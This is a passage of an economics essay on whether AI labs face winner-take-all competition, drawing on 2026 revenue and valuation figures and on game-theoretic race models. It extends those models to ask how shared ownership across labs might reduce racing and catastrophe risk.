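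Cotra's arithmetic also gives a reason why a lead in AI research might not keep growing. Cotra treats researchers' work and computing power for experiments as equally important. If they are, a rival with ten times the experimental computing power could keep up with a lab whose researchers were ten times as productive. Rivals are also using AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

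### Compute, data and switching costs

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the lab with the most customers can spread that cost more widely than its rivals. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) lists training costs, scarce data and competition for talent among the forces that favour winner-take-all outcomes in AI. Costs like these keep newcomers out, but they would produce a single winner among the labs already competing only if they grew beyond what the second and third labs can raise.

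That hasn't happened. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in one round in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Mowshowitz calculates that by late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $15 billion a year. This would be strange if SpaceX's managers expected a few months of extra computing power to win the race for xAI, unless xAI couldn't use it.

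User data could also lock in a lead, if more users make a better model and a better model attracts more users. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly this feedback improves the model to how fast the data lose their value. Several firms can compete when the ratio is low, but past a threshold the industry tips toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. The paper argues that the ratio was low when labs trained mostly on public text, and that training on human feedback and synthetic data pushes it past the threshold.

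OpenAI's experience suggests that a large head start in one kind of data doesn't necessarily protect a lab's lead. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an early lead with the public, and therefore in data from users, yet Anthropic passed it in revenue in 2026. One reason may be that data from professional programmers, Anthropic's strong point, are worth more than data from casual chats.

Switching costs would let a leader keep its customers after its model stopped being the best. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economic work in which firms first invest in winning customers, then raise prices once those customers would find it hard to leave. In AI, this lock-in depends heavily on whether customers' experience is specific to one model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a business that gets better at using a supplier's model the more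 it adapts that model to its needs, which gives it a reason to stay. That reason is weaker if the business can reuse its experience with a different model.

Rolfes estimates that in early 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending over 40% more in total and OpenAI's about 15% more (net revenue retention of over 140% and about 115%). Lock-in could produce these figures, but so could customers buying from several labs at once and spending more with each. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether a leader could raise prices.

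### Decisive strategic advantage

A lab might also win largely outside the market, by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as a lead big enough to achieve "complete world domination", a phrase they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The lab's AI would have to produce overwhelming economic or military power before anyone else caught up or any government stepped in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would be enough. They add that states that believed it was enough would have a motive to go to war to stop a rival from getting there.

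It's unclear why an ordinary shareholder would want a lab to be able to overpower governments. A share is a claim that courts enforce, so a pension fund's stake in such a lab would be worth whatever the people controlling the AI chose to pay. Those people might value that kind of power, but the payoff formula includes only money.

### Rivals, customers and suppliers take their part

Even if the labs never agree to share the gains, competition leaves much of the value with customers. Suppose the best model saves a law firm $100 on a task. The second-best model saves it $80 and is priced at $5, just enough to cover the cost of running it. The firm would be $75 better off with the second-best model, so the leader can charge at most $25. If the leader's model also costs $5 to run, the leader makes at most $20 and the law firm keeps at least $75.

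An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can put the same limit on prices even if its developer makes no money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) thinks AI's price is more likely to be below its value than above it because of fierce competition from open-source models. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 that are consistent with this. The amounts of money people said they would want in exchange for giving up AI chatbots implied benefits well above the companies' revenues.

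Price competition reduces the prize without necessarily dividing it more evenly between labs. In the law firm example, the leader earns only a fifth of the value of the work, but it earns all the industry's profit because its rival breaks even. V is therefore small but s is 100%, so a founder can still have a strong reason to race, as in the earlier case of a $1 trillion prize.

A flat tax works in a similar way. If the government took half the winnings from whichever lab won, the founder's gain from speeding up would halve, but so would the stake the founder could lose in a catastrophe. The limit would drop only from 10.3 points to 8.6. A tax would discourage the founder much more only if it took a larger fraction from the leader than from the followers.

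Suppliers collect a lot of the money too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of the company's accounts. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was −94% in 2024 and about 40% in 2025, according to Rolfes. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. The usual measures for software companies assume margins above 70%. Anthropic's rising margin suggests that price competition isn't ruinous, though cheaper computing could also explain it.

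Competition also affects what a lab is willing to sell. A lab far ahead of its rivals could withhold its best model and use it to enter other industries, taking gains that would otherwise go to customers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing projects have to sell their most advanced systems to keep up with one another, and that a single project would not face this pressure.

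Ideas move between labs, often with the people who had them. Anthropic's co-founders all came from OpenAI, and within about five years their company was earning more than OpenAI. Labs try to slow this down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy makes sense only if rivals could use the information, and any that leaked would shorten the follower's delay.

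Finally, a government can take the first lab's gains or shut it out of part of the market. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow every lawful use of its models, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. The company's prospectus lists possible nationalisation among its political risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

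### Who was ahead in 2026

According to Rolfes, OpenAI had annualized revenue of $20 billion in February 2026, Anthropic had $14 billion and xAI had $3.2 billion, most of xAI's from the social network X. OpenAI therefore had 59% of the combined revenue of the two largest independent labs. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue grows by a factor of three to four each year, which would have brought it to about $27 billion by then. If so, OpenAI's share fell from 59% to about 37% in three months.

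Axios wrote in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting." Anthropic's revenue rate had grown about fivefold in the first five months of the year, but its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was only 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals', with users disliking several Claude releases and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If customers react to the quality of the latest model within a few months, switching costs can't yet be very high.

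These revenue shares leave out Google and Meta, whose AI earnings are hard to separate from the rest of their business. Including them would reduce the leader's share at every date.

The labs' valuations are weak evidence of how much the first lab to arrive would take. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering, and OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The valuations could be this close because investors expect the two labs to share the market, or because they expect one to take everything and think the odds are nearly even. Both are possible because a share price reflects the average of the possible outcomes, not how far apart they are.

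Changes in price are more informative. In a winner-take-all contest over a fixed prize, good news for one lab is bad news for the other. Yet between February and the later sale, OpenAI's valuation rose by about half, from $840 billion to $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was overtaking it. PitchBook, writing before Anthropic's public filing, expected bad news in either company's prospectus to lower the other's valuation too. Investors seem to have been pricing the size of the industry at least as much as each lab's place in it. This is weak evidence for a shared market, since growth in V can raise both prices whatever s is.

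### What Anthropic has told investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. The plural "companies" describes a small group pulling away from everyone else, and the members of that group could still share the market and even trade places. The prediction doesn't cover the gap between first and second within the group, which is the gap that matters to a founder.

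By 2026 Anthropic was describing the contest in terms of closing the loop. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making this the core of the business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Cotra quotes the company as saying it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Nolan reports that in the same prospectus Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology.

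A prospectus that warns about losing to rivals doesn't prove that managers worry much about it, because lawyers list every way a company might fail so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody told them. A business plan is stronger evidence, because the company is spending money on it. Anthropic's public essay is also fairly direct. *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, a Chinese news report by 龙, quotes a passage saying that whoever continues while others pause may inherit the lead.

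These statements matter even if they turn out to be wrong, because a lab's owners decide whether to race based on the prize they expect. If they believe that second place will be worth nothing, they will accept the risks in the top row of the table.

### Winner-take-all, winner-take-most or a shared market?

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits a market that a few labs share. The costs are too high for dozens of competitors, but several companies can pay them. Customers respond to better models, and the lead in revenue changed hands within months. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds forces toward both concentration and renewal, with the outcome likely to depend on which is stronger. Among the labs, renewal has kept pace with concentration so far.

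That record comes mostly from a period when AI contributed much less to AI research than it does now. Winner-take-most, in which the leader gets more than half the gains and its rivals keep substantial businesses, becomes plausible if research keeps accelerating and the leader can use a lead of a few months to lock in chip supplies or customers. Winner-take-all has much weaker support. It would require a lead so wide that the second lab's model was nearly worthless, and a government willing to let one company keep the gains.

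## What do models of the race say about owners who hold one lab or several?

The payoff formula covers one decision by one lab, but a lab's best speed also depends on how fast its rivals go. Researchers have modeled this with game theory. In the models below, each lab cares only about its own payoff, as it would if its owners held nothing in its rivals. But every model also includes what a lab loses when a rival wins, and shared ownership would shrink that loss.

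### Enmity between teams

The usual starting point is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models several teams building AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise, everyone gets 0.

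Armstrong and colleagues use e, which they call "enmity", to measure how much worse it is for a team if another team wins. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but sees a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the follower can win only by picking a level below s − Δ. Going just below it is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster is at least 70%. With the same lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.6, and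 complete safety if enmity is 0.3 or less.

A shareholder who owns a fraction a of one team and b of the other gets b/a times as much when the other team wins. If the shareholder has no other wealth, their enmity e is therefore 1 − λ, where λ = b/a. The founder in the first example would have $1.1 trillion if their lab won and $0.1 trillion if another did, for an enmity of 0.91. The fund would have $2 trillion either way, so its enmity is zero. A diversified investor like this would choose complete safety for whichever team it controlled.

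How much partial overlap helps depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.3, raising λ from 0 to 0.4 lifts the most safety the leader can maintain from 0.3 to 0.5. If the teams are level, Δ is zero, and so is Δ/e for any enmity above zero. Each team can then win by cutting safety slightly below the other's, so unless λ is 1, they undercut each other until safety reaches zero.

*Racing to the Precipice* also found, surprisingly, that teams may take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one commenter proposed merging teams so that there would be fewer of them and the largest would be capable enough to take more safety precautions.

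### When everyone bears the same loss

A close race is also the subject of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are each able to deploy AGI at a cost of I. The AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, whoever deploys first gets a fraction 1 − S of the value and the other player gets S. If it isn't, both players lose D. The leader's payoff L and the follower's payoff F are

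L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise will go first as soon as L exceeds F. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV = I, which gives the value at which the players rush to deploy:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. D isn't in the formula, so making the catastrophe ten times worse would not delay deployment at all.

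Deployment pays in its own right only if L is above zero, which requires V to exceed

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between V_P and V_S the "suicide region", where the players deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so.

In an invented example, deployment costs $1 trillion, the follower's share is 10%, the chance of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe costs each player $20 trillion. The players rush to deploy once AGI is worth about $1.6 trillion, but the leader expects a loss unless AGI is worth at least about $6.9 trillion. If AGI is worth $4 trillion, the leader expects to lose $2.1 trillion and the follower $3.7 trillion, so each player would rather lead. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe makes both outcomes $4 trillion worse, so leading is still better by $1.6 trillion.

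The suicide region exists whenever (1 − π)D is greater than SI/(1 − 2S). (The condition printed in Tan's proof is different and doesn't follow from the two thresholds.) If the follower gets nothing, any expected loss from catastrophe is enough to create the region. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it raises V_S but not V_P.

The loss cancels only because a player can't escape it by waiting. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which both sides survive if neither attacks, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a race game in which the loss falls on the winner alone. As the maximum risk rises from 10% to 90%, the most common strategy in the game's theoretical benchmark changes from always playing unsafe to starting safe and then copying the opponent. People may be less sensitive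 to risk than players in the benchmark. Domingos and Han ran the two-player game with human subjects and found no clear difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

Tan's argument is weakest in comparing leading only with following. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out a similar game with a third possibility, that nobody builds and nothing happens. In the $4 trillion example, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing $2.1 trillion. A player who trusted the rival to wait would wait too. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model covers the period before a race starts. Once the race is under way, Tan assumes that each player expects the other to accelerate.

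### How many firms does it take?

The political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but theirs depends on the number of firms. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they still race.

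Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI is worth $10 trillion to the winner and doom costs each firm $5 trillion. With two firms and a 20% risk of doom, each expects to gain $3 trillion. With ten firms and a 40% risk, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning if doom is avoided, and expects to lose $1.4 trillion. A firm that dropped out would still face almost the same risk from the other nine and would expect to lose nearly $2 trillion, so it stays in. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." An investor who owns all ten equally gains nothing from one firm winning rather than another.

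Giving firms more money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Dziuda says that with few firms, more money can improve safety because a firm can then spend on both speed and caution. Consolidation can therefore help in some markets, as can a firm's credible promise to go slower, since its competitors should respond by slowing down too.

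More firms do not mean more danger in every model. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everybody if it crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently. Only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If that is right, giving one lab diversified owners would do little good while another still had a concentrated owner.

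### When high risk stops a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the shared loss does not cancel. Two firms can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the maximum), while safety research advances at a steady speed g, below 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so only the leader can reduce it by slowing down.

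A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the firms keep the frontier level with safety research. Racing instead makes a firm faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm's speed changes, its own profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race, compares with these two numbers:

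| Hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, and racing in all circumstances is not |

In the top row, the extra growth outweighs the danger, so either firm would break an agreement to pace. In the bottom row, a leader facing a rival that always races does better by slowing down for a while, because the safety it gains is worth more than the lead it gives up.

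Trust matters in the middle row. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the hazard of 0.9 falls between the two limits, 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

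Even when risk is high, the leader prefers to keep racing if safety research is too far behind, because it would have to pause for a long time while still exposed to danger from its existing models. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because if firms can see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others respond. In the middle band, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough.

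Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss shareholders, but their limits imply where shared ownership would matter. An investor with equal stakes in both firms cares about their combined profits. Below the lower limit, this investor would also prefer that both firms race, if we ignore the investor's other assets. In the middle band, the investor would want both to pace, even if the leader didn't profit from slowing down. Shared ownership could therefore move the firms from the bad equilibrium to the good one. The case for pacing is stronger if a disaster would also destroy the investor's other wealth, and Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about social losses in general.

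Without shared owners, each firm has to rely on the other to act rationally. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that would each prefer to stop if and only if the other stops. If each has strong enough doubts that the other is rational, then with probability one they race until disaster strikes. If their doubts are moderate, they may either race or stop immediately. If both firms are rational and each is highly confident that the other is, they are very unlikely to race forever.

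### Gan's hurdle

Gan quantifies the forces that drive a race. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on building more capable models. A larger share gets the lab to the end of this period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous models safer.

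A lab's payoff has three factors multiplied together:

(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × (discount for the wait) × (Πp + B)

Here p is the lab's chance of winning the prize, Π is the prize, and B is what the lab is worth whether it wins or not. In the baseline, three labs compete for a prize of 3B. The winner ends up with two-thirds of the industry's value and each of the others with a sixth, so the race is winner-take-most rather than winner-take-all.

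Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The parameter κ, set at 0.075 per month, measures how much a lead matters. At that value, a lab one year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

Suppose three evenly matched labs are racing and one considers delaying its arrival by a month. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month (3% a year), waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. This costs it another 2.5%, because the prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected stake, and brings the total cost to 2.75%. The delay makes the industry safer, but only by a third as much as if all three labs had delayed. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard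 by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

That is the hurdle. The hazard here is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and it can exceed 100% because the chance of catastrophe is one minus e to the power of minus the hazard. With N labs, a discount rate of r and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's value (π meant the chance of safety in Tan's model), the hurdle is

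Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The hurdle for a single lab has three parts. Discounting contributes r, or 0.25% a month. A lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it would remove by slowing down, which adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5%. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5%. Under a common rule that slows every lab together, the labs' odds of winning the prize don't change and the entire reduction in hazard is counted, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25%.

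Labs keep speeding up until one more month of delay is worth exactly their hurdle. The table shows where they stop in Gan's baseline and what happens without one force or both:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
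| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop that a common rule would achieve. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total drop. The average of the two shares is 65%. The forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including better odds of the prize.

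The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe when the labs race. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle rather than 33 times. A common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that drop if Gan removes it first, 20% if second, and 44% on average.

These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research, and picks the value of κ that produces this share. The contest part of the hurdle is therefore the remainder after discounting and the hazard externality, not a measurement of how much labs care about winning. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the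 50%, because those two forces alone push labs above it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though for AI in general and not for a rapid takeoff. The fit also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months.

### Adding shared owners

Gan doesn't consider who owns the labs, so the formula below is not in Gan's paper. It follows from Gan's payoffs with one change: whoever decides a lab's speed counts a dollar of any rival's payoff as λ dollars of its own. The hurdle then becomes

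[Nr + (1 − λ)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + λ(N − 1)]

The decision-maker now counts a fraction λ of each rival's gains and losses. This shrinks the numerator, because whatever a lab gains from better odds of winning, its rivals lose. It also increases the denominator, because slowing down makes the rivals safer too. The discounting term stays the same, because a lab that arrives later delays only its own payoff.

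| Rival weight (λ) | Hurdle, per month | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | about 24 months | about 62% |
| 0.25 | 4.25% | about 30 months | about 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | about 40 months | about 28% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The lengths and risks in the middle three rows are interpolations between cases that Gan solved. They assume that all three labs have the same λ.

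When λ is 1, the common rule is unnecessary. Each lab already behaves as it would under the rule, because its decision-maker counts everything the rule accounts for. Gan finds the same result when every lab immediately publishes all it learns about making models more capable, so that no lab can get ahead.

The first increase in overlap lowers the hurdle the most. Going from 0 to 0.1 takes off 2 points, while going from 0.9 to 1 takes off only about 0.3. This is more encouraging than the payoff formula, in which the fund needed a λ of at least 0.64 before it preferred restraint. The fund could only speed up or not, and an owner facing that choice may need a lot of overlap to change their mind. A lab in Gan's model can slow down a little, so even a small overlap has some effect.

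Merging labs has a similar effect. Gan's hurdle is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four. Going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle about as much as giving all three a λ of 0.19.

Few people who run labs have a λ that high. An Anthropic co-founder's estimated λ of 0.0006 leaves the hurdle at 8.2%. Google's average λ across its four rivals is about 0.03, which would lower the hurdle only to 7.6%. An index fund's λ at Alphabet, 0.40, would lower it to 2.9%, but index funds don't decide how fast Google DeepMind moves.

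Other assets also lower the hurdle, because a catastrophe would destroy them. If a controller has a fraction c of their expected wealth in the lab and no stake in rival labs, Gan's hurdle is multiplied by c. Dharmapala and Khanna found that controllers of technology firms have an average of 65% of their wealth in the firm, which gives a hurdle of 5.4%. A controller with 10% of their wealth in the lab would have a hurdle of about 0.8%. That controller would still have raced in the first example, because it offered only one step and the risk was under the limit.

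In the lower-risk case, the hurdle falls from 1.7% to about 1.0% with a λ of 0.25 and to about 0.6% with a λ of 0.5. Overlap still reduces racing, but there is less racing to prevent.

Suppose only one lab has diversified owners, and they slow it to the speed that the common rule would set. In Gan's baseline, its two rivals respond by cutting research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is better than Polborn's model would imply, where the most reckless player sets the pace for everybody, but it is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up, because the slowdown would make the prize easier for them to win.

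### Why Tan's model gives a different answer

Making the same change to Tan's model gives a much less hopeful result, and this extension isn't in Tan's paper either. For an owner with a rival weight of λ, leading is worth L + λF and following is worth F + λL. The gain from leading is the difference:

(L + λF) − (F + λL) = (1 − λ)(L − F)

If λ is below 1, this is positive whenever L is greater than F. An owner with a λ of 0.9 gains only a tenth as much from leading as a founder does, but rushes to deploy at the same value of AGI, so partial overlap does not change V_P. The gain disappears only when λ is 1, and the owner then has no reason to care which lab deploys. Tan's proposal to share the prize after a lab has won does raise V_P, because the leader still pays the whole cost of deployment but keeps less of the reward.

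The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what one lab's restraint achieves. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down removes some of the danger, and an owner who also has stakes in its rivals values that more highly. In Tan's model, a lab that holds back removes no danger, since the rival deploys an equally risky system instead. Restraint then affects only who gets the prize, and an owner with a larger stake in one lab than in the other prefers that lab to win, however small the difference. The level race in *Racing to the Precipice* has the same all-or-nothing outcome, because a lab can take the win from its rival at almost no extra risk.

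A small change to Tan's game connects the two results. Suppose that if one lab holds back, the rival deploys with some probability, and otherwise nobody deploys. In the $4 trillion example, the leader loses $2.1 trillion and the follower loses $3.7 trillion. An owner with no stake in the rival would deploy only if the chance of the rival deploying was above 58%. That threshold rises to 72% with a λ of 0.25 and 84% with a λ of 0.5. With a λ of 1, the owner would never deploy at a loss. Partial overlap therefore helps if restraint by one lab has some chance of preventing the danger.

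Gan's model may fit better while labs are still months or years from transformative AI, because each lab's models are then a separate source of danger and slowing one lab gains time. Tan's may fit better in the last weeks, when two labs might have nearly identical systems ready and each might be almost certain that the other was about to deploy. Moderate overlap in ownership would then have little effect, and Google's λ of 0.03 would have little effect in either model. In the modified game, it raises the necessary chance that the rival deploys anyway from 58% to 60%.

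## Is a diversified investor better off if the labs slow down?

An investor with equal stakes in every lab gains nothing when one lab overtakes another, but may gain or lose a lot depending on how soon any lab builds transformative AI. If every lab took an extra year, this investor would still own the same stake in the winner. AI's profits and its effects on the other companies in the portfolio would start a year later, but safety research would have another year to catch up.

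Gan's hurdle of 0.25% a month under a common rule already implies that slowing down is cheap for the labs' owners as a group. But Gan counts only what the labs are worth at the end of the race, and leaves out customers and losses elsewhere in the economy. A pension fund also has to count the effects on its other holdings.

### What speed does to a whole portfolio

The most obvious gain from speed is earlier profit. A year's delay pushes all the profits from transformative AI back by a year. At a discount rate of 5%, this reduces their present value by just under 5%, however fast they grow afterwards.

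The investor also owns many of the labs' customers. In the earlier example, a law firm keeps $75 of every $100 that AI saves it. The lab's owners lose that $75, but someone who also owns the law firm does not. If law firms then compete by cutting their fees, the savings pass to their clients. A diversified investor keeps the savings that stay with companies in the portfolio and loses those that reach households. Price competition between labs therefore costs this investor less than it costs a founder.

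Some of the other companies will suffer. *AI and the Economy* sorts firms into those that gain directly from AI, those that adapt, those that come under heavy pressure and those that disappear. If an AI lab takes $1 billion of profit from a software company, an investor who owns 1% of each is no worse off, but an investor who owns a smaller share of the lab than of the software company, or none because the lab is private, loses.

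Faster AI development could also bring cures and longer lives sooner. A 70-year-old American has about a 2% chance of dying within a year, and a year's delay could be fatal to someone whose disease transformative AI would quickly have cured. A pension fund's accounts don't include this benefit and may even count it as a cost, because a fund that has promised pensions for life owes more if its members live longer.

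A diversified investor has to weigh these gains against the risk of a catastrophe, which would destroy the whole portfolio, and against the money labs spend trying to beat each other.

### Spending the prize to win it

Suppose three firms compete for a prize worth $9 trillion, and spending more improves a firm's chances. If they spend equally, each has a one-in-three chance, worth $3 trillion. A firm that spends less than $3 trillion still expects a profit, so each can afford to outspend the others, and the others have a reason to match it. If this continues until each has spent $3 trillion, each expects to break even. An investor who owns all three is certain to collect the $9 trillion but has spent $9 trillion to get it. If each firm had spent $100 billion instead, their chances would have been the same and the investor would have kept $8.7 trillion.

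Economists call this rent dissipation, a rent being profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. Firms usually stop short of spending the whole prize. In a standard model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each of three firms spends two-ninths of the prize. Here that is $2 trillion each, which leaves the owners $3 trillion of the $9 trillion prize. If each firm's decision-maker puts a rival weight of λ on the other firms' profits, spending falls by the fraction λ. A λ of 0.5 would cut it to $1 trillion each and leave the owners $6 trillion.

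If three labs each spent the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing, someone who owned all three would need the industry to earn $2.4 trillion before computing costs to break even. Labs are betting on far larger sums. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, abundanist notes that SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion in its filing, with about 80% of that in business applications. The world market for IT and software is $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so abundanist infers that the rest must come from replacing white-collar wages. Abundanist argues that the windfall is an illusion created by overspending, inflated share prices and an arms race.

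Investors don't seem to expect spending on the race to use up the whole prize, though they could be wrong. A lab's valuation is what they think will be left after its future spending, and late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.75 trillion. If investors expected the race to use up the whole prize, they would value the two labs at little more than their existing assets.

The $800 billion also overstates the waste. Labs need much of that computing to serve customers, who pay for it. A lab that slowed down could use the computing it saved on research to serve more customers. Gan's payoffs leave out revenue from customers, so the model may understate what owners would gain from a slower race.

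A diversified investor also gets back some of what the labs spend by owning shares in their suppliers. A Microsoft shareholder, for example, benefits from the profit Microsoft makes on OpenAI's payments. The real loss to such an investor is the electricity, construction and engineers' time used to train several similar models where fewer would do.

### How markets have reacted to AI news

If faster AI were good for the average company, share prices as a whole should rise when a lab releases a surprisingly capable model. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They grouped the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer or further away around that time. After both kinds of release,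 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around randomly chosen dates.

These results are weak evidence that faster AI leaves the value of a broad portfolio roughly unchanged. The main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it. The S&P 500 often moves by several per cent over such a period for unrelated reasons, which could easily hide a gain or loss of 1%.

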